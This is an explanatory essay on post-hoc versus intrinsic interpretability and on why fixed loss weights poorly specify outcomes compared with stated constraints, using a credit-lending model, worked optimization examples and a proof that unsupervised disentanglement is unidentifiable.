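# Post-hoc and Intrinsic Interpretability, and Why Loss Weights Are a Poor Way for Users to Steer a Learned Representation

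## Explaining a model afterwards, building it to be readable, and what a loss weight does

Interpretability research studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs and how to help people follow that process. Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a finished model's decisions. Intrinsic interpretability, also called inherent interpretability or interpretability by design, is the property of a model built so that people can read its own computing parts. Both approaches face the same difficulty, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

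Users have some control over training. Many training procedures optimize for several goals at once, and a loss weight is a number that sets how much one goal counts relative to another. A developer who wants a credit model to disregard gender may be able to adjust only this number, and must then work out what the adjustment did.

### A lender's model

Suppose a lender receives loan applications with 23 entries each, such as months since the oldest account opened and share of accounts never delinquent. The first part of a neural network turns each application into ten numbers. A smaller second part turns those numbers into a probability of default, which the lender uses to approve or refuse the loan. The ten numbers are the model's representation of the application, and each one is a latent dimension. Nobody chose what each dimension stands for. The fourth might track the length of the applicant's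 credit history, a blend of that and their debts, or something that has no name.

Training a model means reducing a quantity called the loss. A common loss for predicting default is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For an applicant who defaulted, the loss is 0.22 if the model had predicted an 80% chance of default and 1.61 if it had predicted 20%. The training algorithm averages this loss over past applicants and repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average.

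Now the lender also wants the ten numbers to give away as little as possible about gender. The developer adds a term that grows when another network can guess gender from them:

L = L_task + λ·L_extra

Here λ is the loss weight, also called the "penalty coefficient" or "regularization strength". The developer fixes it before training. At λ = 0, the extra goal has no influence. At λ = 0.5, a fall of 1 in L_extra offsets a rise of 0.5 in L_task. This arithmetic is the same for any extra term the developer can write as a formula.

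Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, criticises this arrangement from an industry practitioner's point of view. The paper deals with systems that combine an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds it, with an adversary that tries to guess a protected attribute from the compressed version. The loss is the rebuilding error plus α times a term for the adversary's success. (Knobbout describes α as the importance of rebuilding over concealment, but in the formula a larger α favours concealment.) Knobbout objects that nobody knows beforehand how the two terms relate on a given dataset, that no value of α guarantees any level of concealment, and that a developer cannot justify the chosen value to the people affected by it. The last objection is a practitioner's judgement, since Knobbout cites no study of stakeholders to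 support it. A badly chosen value can produce an encoder that hides nothing, or one that gives the same output for everybody. Knobbout proposes instead setting a limit that the model must meet, for example that a very competent adversary should not exceed 60% accuracy at guessing gender from a loan application. Training then looks for the lowest rebuilding error among the encoders that satisfy the limit.

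### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers called all kinds of models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he separated two meanings of the term. Transparency is about how a model works, while post-hoc explanation is about what else people can learn from it. A post-hoc explanation may be useful even when it does not describe the model's mechanism.

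Lipton divides transparency into three properties. A model has simulatability if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee this for deep networks. The lender's network has none of these properties. No loan officer could run it by hand, its ten numbers have no assigned meanings, and a second training run might produce ten different numbers that predict just as well.

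We can still explain such a model post hoc, and Lipton observes that people can explain themselves only in this way, since we give reasons for our decisions without knowing how our brains produced them. But these explanations can mislead. Lipton also recalls admissions decisions that institutions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" but that disguised racial or gender discrimination.

A more recent survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes intrinsic from post-hoc methods by where the readable parts sit. A method is intrinsic if those parts lie on the path the computation has to take, so that changing one changes the output. (Stricter definitions exist, including one with five formal conditions.) By this test, a letter of reasons that the lender's software prints alongside a refusal is post-hoc, however clear it is, because editing the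 letter would not change the decision.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends that decisions that seriously affect people's lives use models that people can read, instead of explanations of models they can't. The argument depends on faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for a tenth of cases, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

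Even if an explanation model matches the original model's outputs, it may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in it, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that imitates COMPAS can pick up the correlation and still predict its scores well.

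Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least on structured data with meaningful features. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), a group that includes Rudin, trained a credit model on about 10,000 real applications for home-equity credit, with 23 features each. Their model also reduces each application to ten numbers, but each is a named risk score. "Trade Open Time", for instance, uses only three features about the length of the applicant's credit history and gives a probability of default. A final layer multiplies each score by a coefficient that cannot be negative, adds the results, and converts the sum into an overall risk. For one demonstration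 applicant, the model predicted a 95.2% risk of default. Delinquency contributed 1.973 points to the underlying sum and Trade Open Time 1.947, and a loan officer can see which entries in the application produced either score.

The model reached an average accuracy of 73.8% on applications held back from training. Neural networks with two to eight layers, given the same prepared inputs, reached between 70.5% and 73.1%. The preparation explains some of the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues had cut each feature into ranges, which improved every type of model they tried and brought most of them to similar performance. To make the model readable, the researchers chose the ten groups from knowledge of the domain and imposed a hard constraint on the coefficients so that a worse record could never lower the estimated risk. They did not use a loss weight to get either property. Their loss does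 include a penalty on large coefficients, but its purpose is to prevent overfitting.

Lipton's paper already contained the main reply to Rudin, which is that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable. With enough variables or depth, any of them can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, and a coefficient on an input that nobody understands explains little. Simple coefficients can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

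Rudin accepts much of this. *Stop Explaining* offers no all-purpose definition of interpretability and treats it as a set of constraints that make a model useful to someone in a particular field. A small number of terms is a common example. Researchers still disagree about how often a model small enough to read can match a large one. Chen and colleagues' results on tabular credit data support Rudin's view. Readable models are less promising for images and text, because a single pixel or word means so little. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

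### What post-hoc methods can find out

A lender that keeps its neural network can choose from three main families of post-hoc method. One of them, feature attribution, gives each input a score for its influence on the output. Saliency maps do this for images, and the widely used tools SHAP and LIME do it for many kinds of data. For a refused loan application, such a tool might give a short credit history the highest score. Barez and colleagues point out that attribution shows which inputs mattered but not what the model did with them. They add that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some produce nearly the same results even after the model's parameters are changed.

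Surrogate models are the imitations Rudin had in mind. Some imitate a model everywhere. Others imitate it only near one case, as LIME does by fitting a small linear model around a single applicant. Several partial accounts of one model can conflict. Chen and colleagues describe notices that a credit agency might attach to a score. In one, the agency praises the customer for using little credit, and in another it warns that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. The customer cannot tell from these whether to borrow more or less.

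Probing examines the representation itself. A researcher freezes the model, collects its internal numbers for many inputs, and trains a small classifier to predict some property from them. If the classifier can predict gender from the lender's ten numbers, gender is decodable. The researcher must name the property in advance, as Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The lender could probe for gender, age and postcode and still miss a dimension that varies with something nobody thought to label.

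All of these methods require someone to check that the explanation fits the model. A survey of researchers and practitioners in *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, included nine people who worked only with interpretable models and used no post-hoc methods. The paper connects this with such models being faithful by construction, which means their users didn't need to do that check. The group is small, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its size.

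A probe can decode information that a model doesn't use, which matters for loss weights. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense was useless for the task. A probe still recovered tense from one model's representations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a similar model trained on the usual mix of tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. With random vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance. In an artificial task, they added a letter at random to half the training strings, and a probe could detect that too. Smaller representations held less of this irrelevant information, so the problem may be slightly smaller for a lender whose representation has only ten numbers.

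The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes, then copied parts of its internal activity from one image's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the activity at image patches containing shapes, yet copying that activity did not change the count. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying the activity at a single patch could change the count from one to two.

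A probe can identify some of the features a model uses, even when most of the features it ranks highly have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in a language model and split the model's activity into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite another model's activity as a few active features out of many. They ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common, and chance would give fewer than one. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features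 flipped 1%.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or of White Americans. Approval rates were nearly equal, at 27.13% and 27.27%. Inside the model, the average difference between the paired representations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The researchers multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the model's activity for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. In the middle layers, the largest multiple turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, as did shifting refused applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction. The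 experiment shows that decisions can respond to this information when it is greatly amplified, but the nearly equal approval rates suggest that they mostly do not on ordinary applications.

A lender who asks whether a model "ignores" gender can therefore get three different answers from comparing approval rates, training a probe and intervening on the representation.

### Where the loss weight comes in

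A loss weight acts during training, before there is a finished model to explain, so it is not a post-hoc method. It does not make a model readable either. Suppose the lender raises λ from 1 to 10 and trains again. The pressure against gender information is now ten times as strong relative to the task, and the developer can measure both losses at the end. But the formula does not assign a meaning to any of the ten numbers in the representation. Gender information may have disappeared from the fourth number, spread thinly across all ten, or survived in a form that this adversary misses and a better one would catch. Information about income may also have been lost. To learn which of these happened, the developer must probe the new representation, run an attribution method or fit a surrogate, and each of these has its own doubts. The case against loss weights as a tool for human understanding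 is that the user needs post-hoc explanation to discover what effect a weight had.

In activation steering, a user edits a trained model's internal activity while it runs, as Tripathy and Buckmann did. The parameters never change, so the user can stop steering at any time. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, contrast this with methods that change the parameters through training, which is the only way a loss weight works.

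Extra loss terms can still be a good idea. Lipton suggested richer loss functions as one way to bring training goals closer to real ones, and some weights have a plain meaning. In an example from Rudin, training a rule-based model means minimising the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times its number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point, which is 100 fewer mistakes on 10,000 past applications. This trade-off is easy to understand because both terms count familiar things. The algorithm behind the three-rule list also finds the exact optimum, and the result is a list that people can read. The lender's λ is harder to interpret because it multiplies the score of an adversarial network, and the resulting representation is ten unnamed numbers.

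A blanket statement that loss weights are hard to understand would therefore be false. The claim has three parts, which call for different evidence:

- A person who sets a loss weight has not stated an outcome. A dependable way to get from a value of λ to a result such as "60% accuracy at guessing gender", before any training, would count against this.
- Training under a loss weight does not produce a representation with readable parts. Latent dimensions that reliably matched things people can name, with no pressure beyond the weighted term, would count against this.
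- People cannot predict or understand what a change in the weight will do. Only studies of people using such weights can settle this.

Either of these can occur without the other. Knobbout's limit of 60% specifies an outcome but doesn't make the ten numbers any easier to understand. The ten scores of Chen and colleagues keep their names whatever penalty the researchers put on large coefficients. A developer who retrains a small model fifty times may learn to predict quite well what the weight does on that dataset, though the dimensions still have no names.

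## What mathematics says a loss weight can set

A lender who wants a representation that hides gender can pose the problem to a training algorithm in two ways. Let x be the model's parameters, f(x) the task loss, and g(x) the quantity the lender wants to keep low, such as an adversary's success at guessing gender.

Weighted sum: minimize f(x) + c·g(x)

Constrained problem: minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε

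Here c is the fixed loss weight. (Optimization textbooks reserve λ for a related number that appears below.) The stated limit, ε, appears only in the second formula. A weight could still achieve the same result if the developer could find the c that leads to g(x) = ε, but such a c exists only in some problems.

### When the right weight exists

A function is convex if its graph is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. Wherever a convex function has zero slope, it is at its lowest value. *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed weights for hard requirements, but begins with the case where they work. If f and g are both convex and x* solves the constrained problem, then under mild conditions there is a number λ*, the Lagrange multiplier, that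 makes the slopes of f and λ*·g cancel at x*. Using λ* as the loss weight therefore gives a weighted sum with zero slope at x*. This sum is also convex, so x* minimizes it.

Equal increases in a loss weight can have unequal effects. For example, f(x) = (x−1)² is smallest at x = 1, and g(x) = x² is smallest at x = 0. The weighted sum (x−1)² + c·x² has slope 2(x−1) + 2cx, so its minimum is at x = 1/(1+c). At that minimum, x² is 1 when c = 0, and 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06 when c = 1, 2 and 3. Raising c from 0 to 1 therefore lowers x² by 0.75, while raising it from 2 to 3 lowers x² by only 0.05.

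With the limit x² ≤ 0.25, the constrained version has the solution x = 0.5 and a multiplier of 1, equal to the weight that gave 0.25. For any limit ε below 1, the matching weight is 1/√ε − 1, so a limit of 0.01 needs a weight of 9. The weight determines the outcome in this problem, and anyone can convert one into the other, but the conversion formula came from solving the problem. Nobody has such a formula for the lender's network, so the developer has to train it to learn which c goes with which g.

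A loss weight sets an exchange rate between losses. At the solution above, where the multiplier is 1, loosening the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers (x−1)² by about 0.01. People sometimes know the rate they want, as with Rudin's rule lists, but it is much harder to say how much default-prediction loss a unit of adversary loss is worth.

The rate also depends on units. Suppose x is a length in metres and someone rewrites the extra term in square centimetres, leaving the first term alone. The extra term is now 10,000 times larger, so its weight must fall from 1 to 0.0001 to give the same answer. The limit also changes, from 0.25 square metres to 2,500 square centimetres, but this is an ordinary conversion and the requirement stays the same. Neural network losses have the same problem, even though nobody chose their units. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*,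 Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models on street scenes to label the parts of an image and to estimate depth. The labelling loss was about ten times the depth loss. Most of the models with the best trade-offs on new images were trained with a labelling weight below 0.2, where the two weights add up to 1. Because the two losses differed so much in size, the low weight does not mean that labelling mattered less.

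### A problem that no weight solves

Training a neural network is usually a non-convex problem. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a one-variable problem adapted from Degrave and Korshunova's *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), which is to minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. Over that range, cos x falls from 1 to 0 while sin x rises from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.5, the best permitted x is the largest one, π/6, where sin x is 0.5 and cos x is 0.866.

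The weighted version minimizes cos x + c·sin x. Its value at three points, for four weights, is:

| Weight c | Sum at x = 0 | Sum at x = π/6 | Sum at x = π/2 | Minimizer over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.50 | π/2 |
| 0.577 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.58 | π/2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0 and π/2 tie |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 0 |

Every weight below 1 gives π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. Every weight above 1 gives 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is higher than it needs to be. No weight gives the correct answer, π/6. The weight 0.577 in the table is the Lagrange multiplier for this limit, and the slopes cancel at π/6, as they did in the convex example. But this weighted sum is shaped like a hill, so at that weight π/6 gives the largest possible sum instead of the smallest.

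The shape of the trade-off curve explains why. If cos x is plotted along one axis and sin x along the other, the points trace a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as x varies. Each point is a best available combination, since one quantity falls only if the other rises. Combinations with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and c sets its tilt. Minimizing the sum means sliding this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the curve. If the curve bowed towards the origin, the line would last touch it somewhere between the ends, and changing the tilt would move that point smoothly. The quarter circle bulges away from the origin, so the last contact is always at an end, and the tilt only determines which one.

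Degrave and Korshunova point out that real trade-off curves often mix the two shapes. A slight change in the weight can then make the result jump from one sagging stretch to another, and the model's starting parameters can also affect where it lands. In their demonstration, they changed only the model, keeping the two losses and the training method the same, and tuning the weight worked for one model but failed for the other. The developer also cannot check the shape in advance because, as Ramirez and colleagues observe, mapping the curve around the limit would require having already solved the constrained problem.

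The problem comes from adding the weighted terms, and a different weighted formula can avoid it. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through the borderline case of a straight trade-off curve, where one exceptional weighting makes every point tie, so no weighting singles out a point in the middle. Chebyshev scalarization minimizes the larger of the weighted terms instead of their sum, and *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that it is not confined to the convex parts of the curve. In the cosine problem, minimizing the larger of cos x and c·sin x gives exactly π/6 when c is √3, about 1.73, but the user would still have to find that value of c.

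*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem in a simple class of neural networks, linear networks that turn each input into a shared representation and then make several predictions from it. If the representation has at least as many numbers as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss at once, so the trade-off curve is a single point and any weights lead to it. With a narrower representation the tasks compete, and some balanced solutions can lie in valleys that no weighted sum reaches. The proofs for narrower representations cover only those with a single number or with one fewer number than there are tasks. Hu and colleagues also tested this by predicting three torques in a robot from a representation of just one number, fitting 100,000 models with random weights. The results clustered where one or two tasks did well,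 and much of the balanced middle stayed empty, although two specialized training methods found solutions there.

In theory, loss weights work better for large networks. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) starts from the fact that common losses are convex in a network's outputs, though not in its parameters. If the network is flexible enough to approximate any function closely, and some further conditions hold, then minimizing the weighted sum at the best multiplier gives nearly the same solution as the constrained problem. The remaining error shrinks as the network becomes more flexible. The cosine problem therefore probably exaggerates the danger for a large model with ordinary output losses. It is less clear whether the result applies to the lender, whose extra term scores the representation rather than the output. The result also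 assumes the best multiplier, which nobody knows before training.

### Searching for the weight

Ramirez and colleagues measured how much work the search can take. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and required that at most 50% of its connections remain active. The extra loss term was the share of active connections, and they looked for a weight that brought this share to within one percentage point of 50%.

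Their first two runs, at weights of 0.001 and 1, left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active. They then repeatedly tried a weight between the closest misses on either side of the target. A weight of 0.032 left 68.1% active, 0.178 left 54.2%, 0.422 left 39.0% and 0.274 left 46.9%. The seventh run, at 0.221, left 50.5%. Increasing the weight a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 1, cut the share of active connections by a factor of a little over three, which few people would have guessed.

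A larger weight always left fewer connections, which made the search short. The experiment is weaker evidence for another of the paper's points, that overshooting a requirement reduces performance, since accuracy on the training data was 99.97% with 25.3% of the connections and 99.99% with 50.5%. Seven runs on a small network are also quick, at about eight minutes each in a separate timing test. The same search on a large model would be very expensive, and with several requirements the developer has to find all the weights together.

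Ramirez and colleagues also argue that, even if finding the right weight took no effort, a stated limit would be better because it is a claim about the model that other people can check, report or contest. If a team changes "at most 60% accuracy at guessing gender" to "at most 70%", anyone who compares the two versions can see that the team relaxed the requirement. Lowering a weight from 10 to 5 may have the same effect, but it can pass for routine tuning. They give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. If it is trained on a weighted sum, it may produce a few in return for slightly more helpful answers, even though nobody wrote down that trade-off.

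This is an argument about accountability, and the paper gives no examples of organisations that hid a relaxed requirement in this way. It acknowledges that a conscientious team could publish the measured level next to the weight, but argues that the weighted formula specifies no required level to compare the measurement with.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrangian method keeps the weighted sum but lets the weight change until the model meets the limit. The changing weight is the multiplier λ, and the procedure is short:

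1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Measure g(x) − ε, the amount by which the model exceeds the limit.
3. Multiply that amount by a step size and add it to λ. If the model is within the limit, the amount is negative and λ falls, but never below zero.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce f(x) + λ·g(x).
5. Return to the second step.

In the convex example, with a limit of 0.25, a step size of 1 and a full minimization in each round, λ goes from 0 to 0.75, 0.83 and 0.88 and approaches 1, while x² goes from 1 to 0.33, 0.30 and 0.28 and approaches 0.25. The user sets the limit of 0.25 and doesn't need to know that the weight approaches 1. For a neural network, the developer usually takes a single training step in each round. A fixed loss weight is the same procedure with λ starting at c and a step size of zero.

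This basic version fails on the cosine problem. Degrave and Korshunova's follow-up post explains that λ grows while the model is over the limit and is still large when the model comes back within it, so λ keeps pushing the model further inside. Then λ shrinks, the model drifts back over the limit, and the cycle repeats. They recommend a fix from a 1988 paper by John Platt and Alan Barr, who added damping, much as a shock absorber stops a car from bouncing. Damping adds another setting to choose, but with a damped update, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct x at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

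They also compared the two approaches on a simple classifier for 400 points, requiring an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one of the two classes. They tried the same 20 values first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for λ. None of the fixed weights gave 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. The Lagrangian method reached the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy. In all the runs that reached it, λ ended between 1.83 and 1.86, which lies between the fixed weights 1 and 2.15, so a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight, as they concede. The test shows that the step size is much easier to choose than the weight, because a poor step size slows the approach to 70%, whereas a poor weight produces a different probability.

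Without the requirement, the classifier's accuracy was 99.75%. The user who asked for 70% got it, but couldn't have known from the request that accuracy would fall by about 15 points. A user who sets a limit on one outcome still has to find out how it affects the other.

Writing down a limit also does not guarantee that the model will meet it. Elenter and colleagues trained a model under several fairness requirements and watched the second half of training, after accuracy had settled. The model breached at least one requirement in 85% of those iterations, so a developer who stopped at an arbitrary moment would probably have had a non-compliant model. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, identify a deeper difficulty. Without convexity, the best multiplier may guarantee only that the limit is met on average across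 several models. For the lender, one encoder might let the adversary reach 50% accuracy and another 70%. Their average meets the 60% limit, but the lender may end up with the second encoder. Some earlier methods accept this and choose between models at random for each decision, which Hu and colleagues also suggest as a way to make the trade-off curve convex. An applicant might reasonably object to random selection, and Elenter and colleagues note that it makes decisions harder to explain. Rahimi and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears under favourable conditions, which depend on the learning problem and not on the training method.

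### Where fixed weights hold up

Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to requirements that are not negotiable. They accept that a weight may describe the problem better for a soft preference, or for one goal among several. If the lender would like a simpler model but has no particular size in mind, any limit would be arbitrary and would rule out a model just over it that nobody considers unacceptable. They also exclude classical penalty methods, which penalize a model only for the amount by which it violates a limit, because those methods still contain the limit.

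They raise several objections to their own position. A fixed weight fits into standard training software and often gives an acceptable result after moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate, especially when the algorithm estimates the violation from small batches of data. And a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. An encoder that holds the adversary to 60% on past applicants could let it reach 65% on next year's. The authors reply that weighted training has the same weakness, which is true, but the objection still counts against the idea that a limit states what will happen in use. It states what the developer asked for on the training data. (Limits on unfairness and on the sparsity of autoencoders have experimental records of their own, which later sections take up.)

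Researchers in multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks together, have defended weighted sums more directly against specialized optimizers, which adjust the balance between tasks throughout training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares several of these optimizers with simply adding up the losses, each with a weight of 1. Once the researchers applied standard techniques against overfitting and instability, no optimizer consistently beat the plain sum on images of overlapping digits, celebrity faces and street scenes, or on simulated robot tasks. On a set of 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three of the optimizers took more than a week.

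Xin and colleagues got a similar result with tuned weights. They trained models to translate from English into both French and Chinese, and every specialized optimizer they tried gave a result on the same trade-off curve as fixed weights. With French and Romanian, weights of about 0.7 for French and 0.3 for Romanian outperformed all the optimizers on both languages when tested on new text. The two groups disagree about how much the choice of weights matters. On the street scenes, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive despite the tenfold gap between the losses, while Xin and colleagues found that balancing the losses was crucial.

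Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, found that within a family of architectures, the ranking of weights from best to worst changed little with network size. A developer could therefore search for weights with a small model and reuse them on a large one. This answers a practical complaint from Ramirez and colleagues, who say that weights rarely transfer from one problem or architecture to another. Royer and colleagues also did not find bulging trade-off curves to be an obstacle in practice, although they allow that such curves may be one in some cases.

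These studies are good evidence that weighted sums can produce accurate models. They do not show that setting a weight specifies an outcome, because the researchers chose the weights after seeing results. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models for each translation curve, one for each combination of nine weightings and six learning rates. Royer and colleagues note that the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of tasks, and they used an automated search that trains a population of models. *AutoScale* (2025), which proposes a way to find the weights within a single run, still describes finding good weights efficiently as a major open challenge.

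Royer and colleagues also write that weights are "easily interpretable" as a measure of a task's importance in the optimization problem. This is a fair description of the formula, but their own results show that it predicts little about the model. When they gave two tasks equal weight, performance was often uneven. In one set of experiments on indoor images, several jointly trained models estimated depth better than a model trained only for that task, but none beat the dedicated model for labelling the parts of the image.

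Degrave and Korshunova make the opposite claim, that a limit has "semantic meaning" and a weight does not. Neither pair of claims is supported by a test on people. A proof that no weight produces π/6 cannot show what a developer expects to happen when changing a weight from 0.2 to 0.4, or whether a loan officer who reads "at most 60% accuracy at guessing gender" knows that 50% would be chance when men and women apply in equal numbers.

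## Why learned dimensions need not mean anything

A lender may bring a loss to the intended value and still end up with ten numbers that nobody can interpret. Many different representations can reach the same loss, and most of them may have dimensions that don't match anything a person could name.

### Two factors and a rotation

Take a collection of pictures of a disc that varies only in size and brightness. Let z₁ be the size and z₂ the brightness, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose the two are independent and each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A readable representation would store z₁ in one latent dimension and z₂ in the other. Another representation rotates this pair by 45 degrees:

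u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

For a picture of a disc with size 2 and brightness 1, the readable pair is (2, 1) and the rotated pair is (2.12, −0.71). If the disc grows to size 3 at the same brightness, only one number in the readable pair changes, giving (3, 1), but both numbers in the rotated pair change, giving (2.83, −1.41). Each rotated dimension mixes size and brightness. The first is high for large, bright discs, and the second is high for small, bright discs.

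The pictures give no reason to prefer one pair to the other. A decoder, the network that turns a representation back into a picture, can undo the rotation and draw the same disc, so the rebuilding error is equal. The rotated numbers are also independent standard Gaussians, because the density of such a pair depends only on its squared distance from zero, which rotation doesn't change. It is 5 for both (2, 1) and (2.12, −0.71). A penalty on statistical dependence between the dimensions is therefore zero in both versions. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values is 3 for this picture before the rotation and 2.83 after, but its average over all pictures is 1.60 in both versions.

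Suppose the rebuilding error is 0.3 and the extra term is 0.8 in both versions. Both then have a total loss of 1.1 with λ = 1 and 8.3 with λ = 10. Their totals are equal for every λ, so changing λ cannot steer training toward the readable version. A stated limit doesn't help either, because both versions meet it or both fail it. Separating them requires a term that has a different value for each version.

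### The general result

Disentanglement is the property that each latent dimension follows one factor of the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem with the discs is not peculiar to Gaussians or to two factors. Their Theorem 1 concerns d > 1 independent factors, whose density is the product p(z₁)·…·p(z_d). For any such factors there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

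- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u

The first property means that changing any one factor changes every output of f. The second means that these outputs have the same distribution as the original factors.

The proof reduces every case to the Gaussian one. The example here is a pair of factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, at the point (0.9, 0.5):

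1. Replace each factor by its percentile. For evenly spread factors this changes nothing.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard Gaussian value at that percentile, which gives (1.28, 0).
3. Rotate. Turning by 45 degrees gives (0.91, −0.91).
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which gives (0.82, 0.18).

Rotation leaves the distribution of independent standard Gaussians unchanged, so the final numbers are again independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Other angles give other functions, hence the infinite family. (The published proof uses a reflection, which works in any number of dimensions.)

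Now suppose a method looks only at the pictures and finds a representation that perfectly separates the factors z. The same pictures could have come from a process whose true factors were f(z). The method would have produced the same representation in that case, and it would have been completely mixed. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement, meaning disentanglement learned without labels, is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. They add that real data may have structure that makes the assumptions reasonable. (The same paper trained more than 12,000 models, which the next section takes up.)

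Researchers call a representation identifiable if the data and the loss determine it uniquely, usually ignoring the order of the dimensions and any rescaling of a single dimension. A model that stores brightness first and measures size on a logarithmic scale still counts as having found the right factors, but a model that rotates them so that each dimension mixes brightness and size does not.

The lender's model learns from labels, but these record whether past borrowers defaulted, not the factors behind the outcome. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) splits a predictor into a part h that produces the representation and a part c that makes a prediction from it. Training on outcomes constrains only the combination of the two. The predictions therefore determine a property of the representation only if that property is the same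 for every pair of h and c that gives those predictions. Few interesting properties meet this condition. For example, a developer could append the applicant's gender to the ten numbers and have c ignore it. Every prediction would stay the same, but a probe would now find gender with perfect accuracy.

The lender's adversary term does distinguish these two networks, because the adversary could read the eleventh number. Weighting that term can therefore favour a representation without gender, but not one with readable dimensions, because a capable adversary can undo a rotation of the ten numbers as easily as a decoder can.

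### What can fix the axes

Theorem 1 does not rule out a difference in loss between the readable and the mixed versions, and the form of the encoder can create one by accident. Most work on unsupervised disentanglement uses variational autoencoders, which turn each picture into a small Gaussian cloud of possible representations and rebuild the picture from a random point in the cloud. The usual encoder can stretch the cloud along each dimension but not tilt it.

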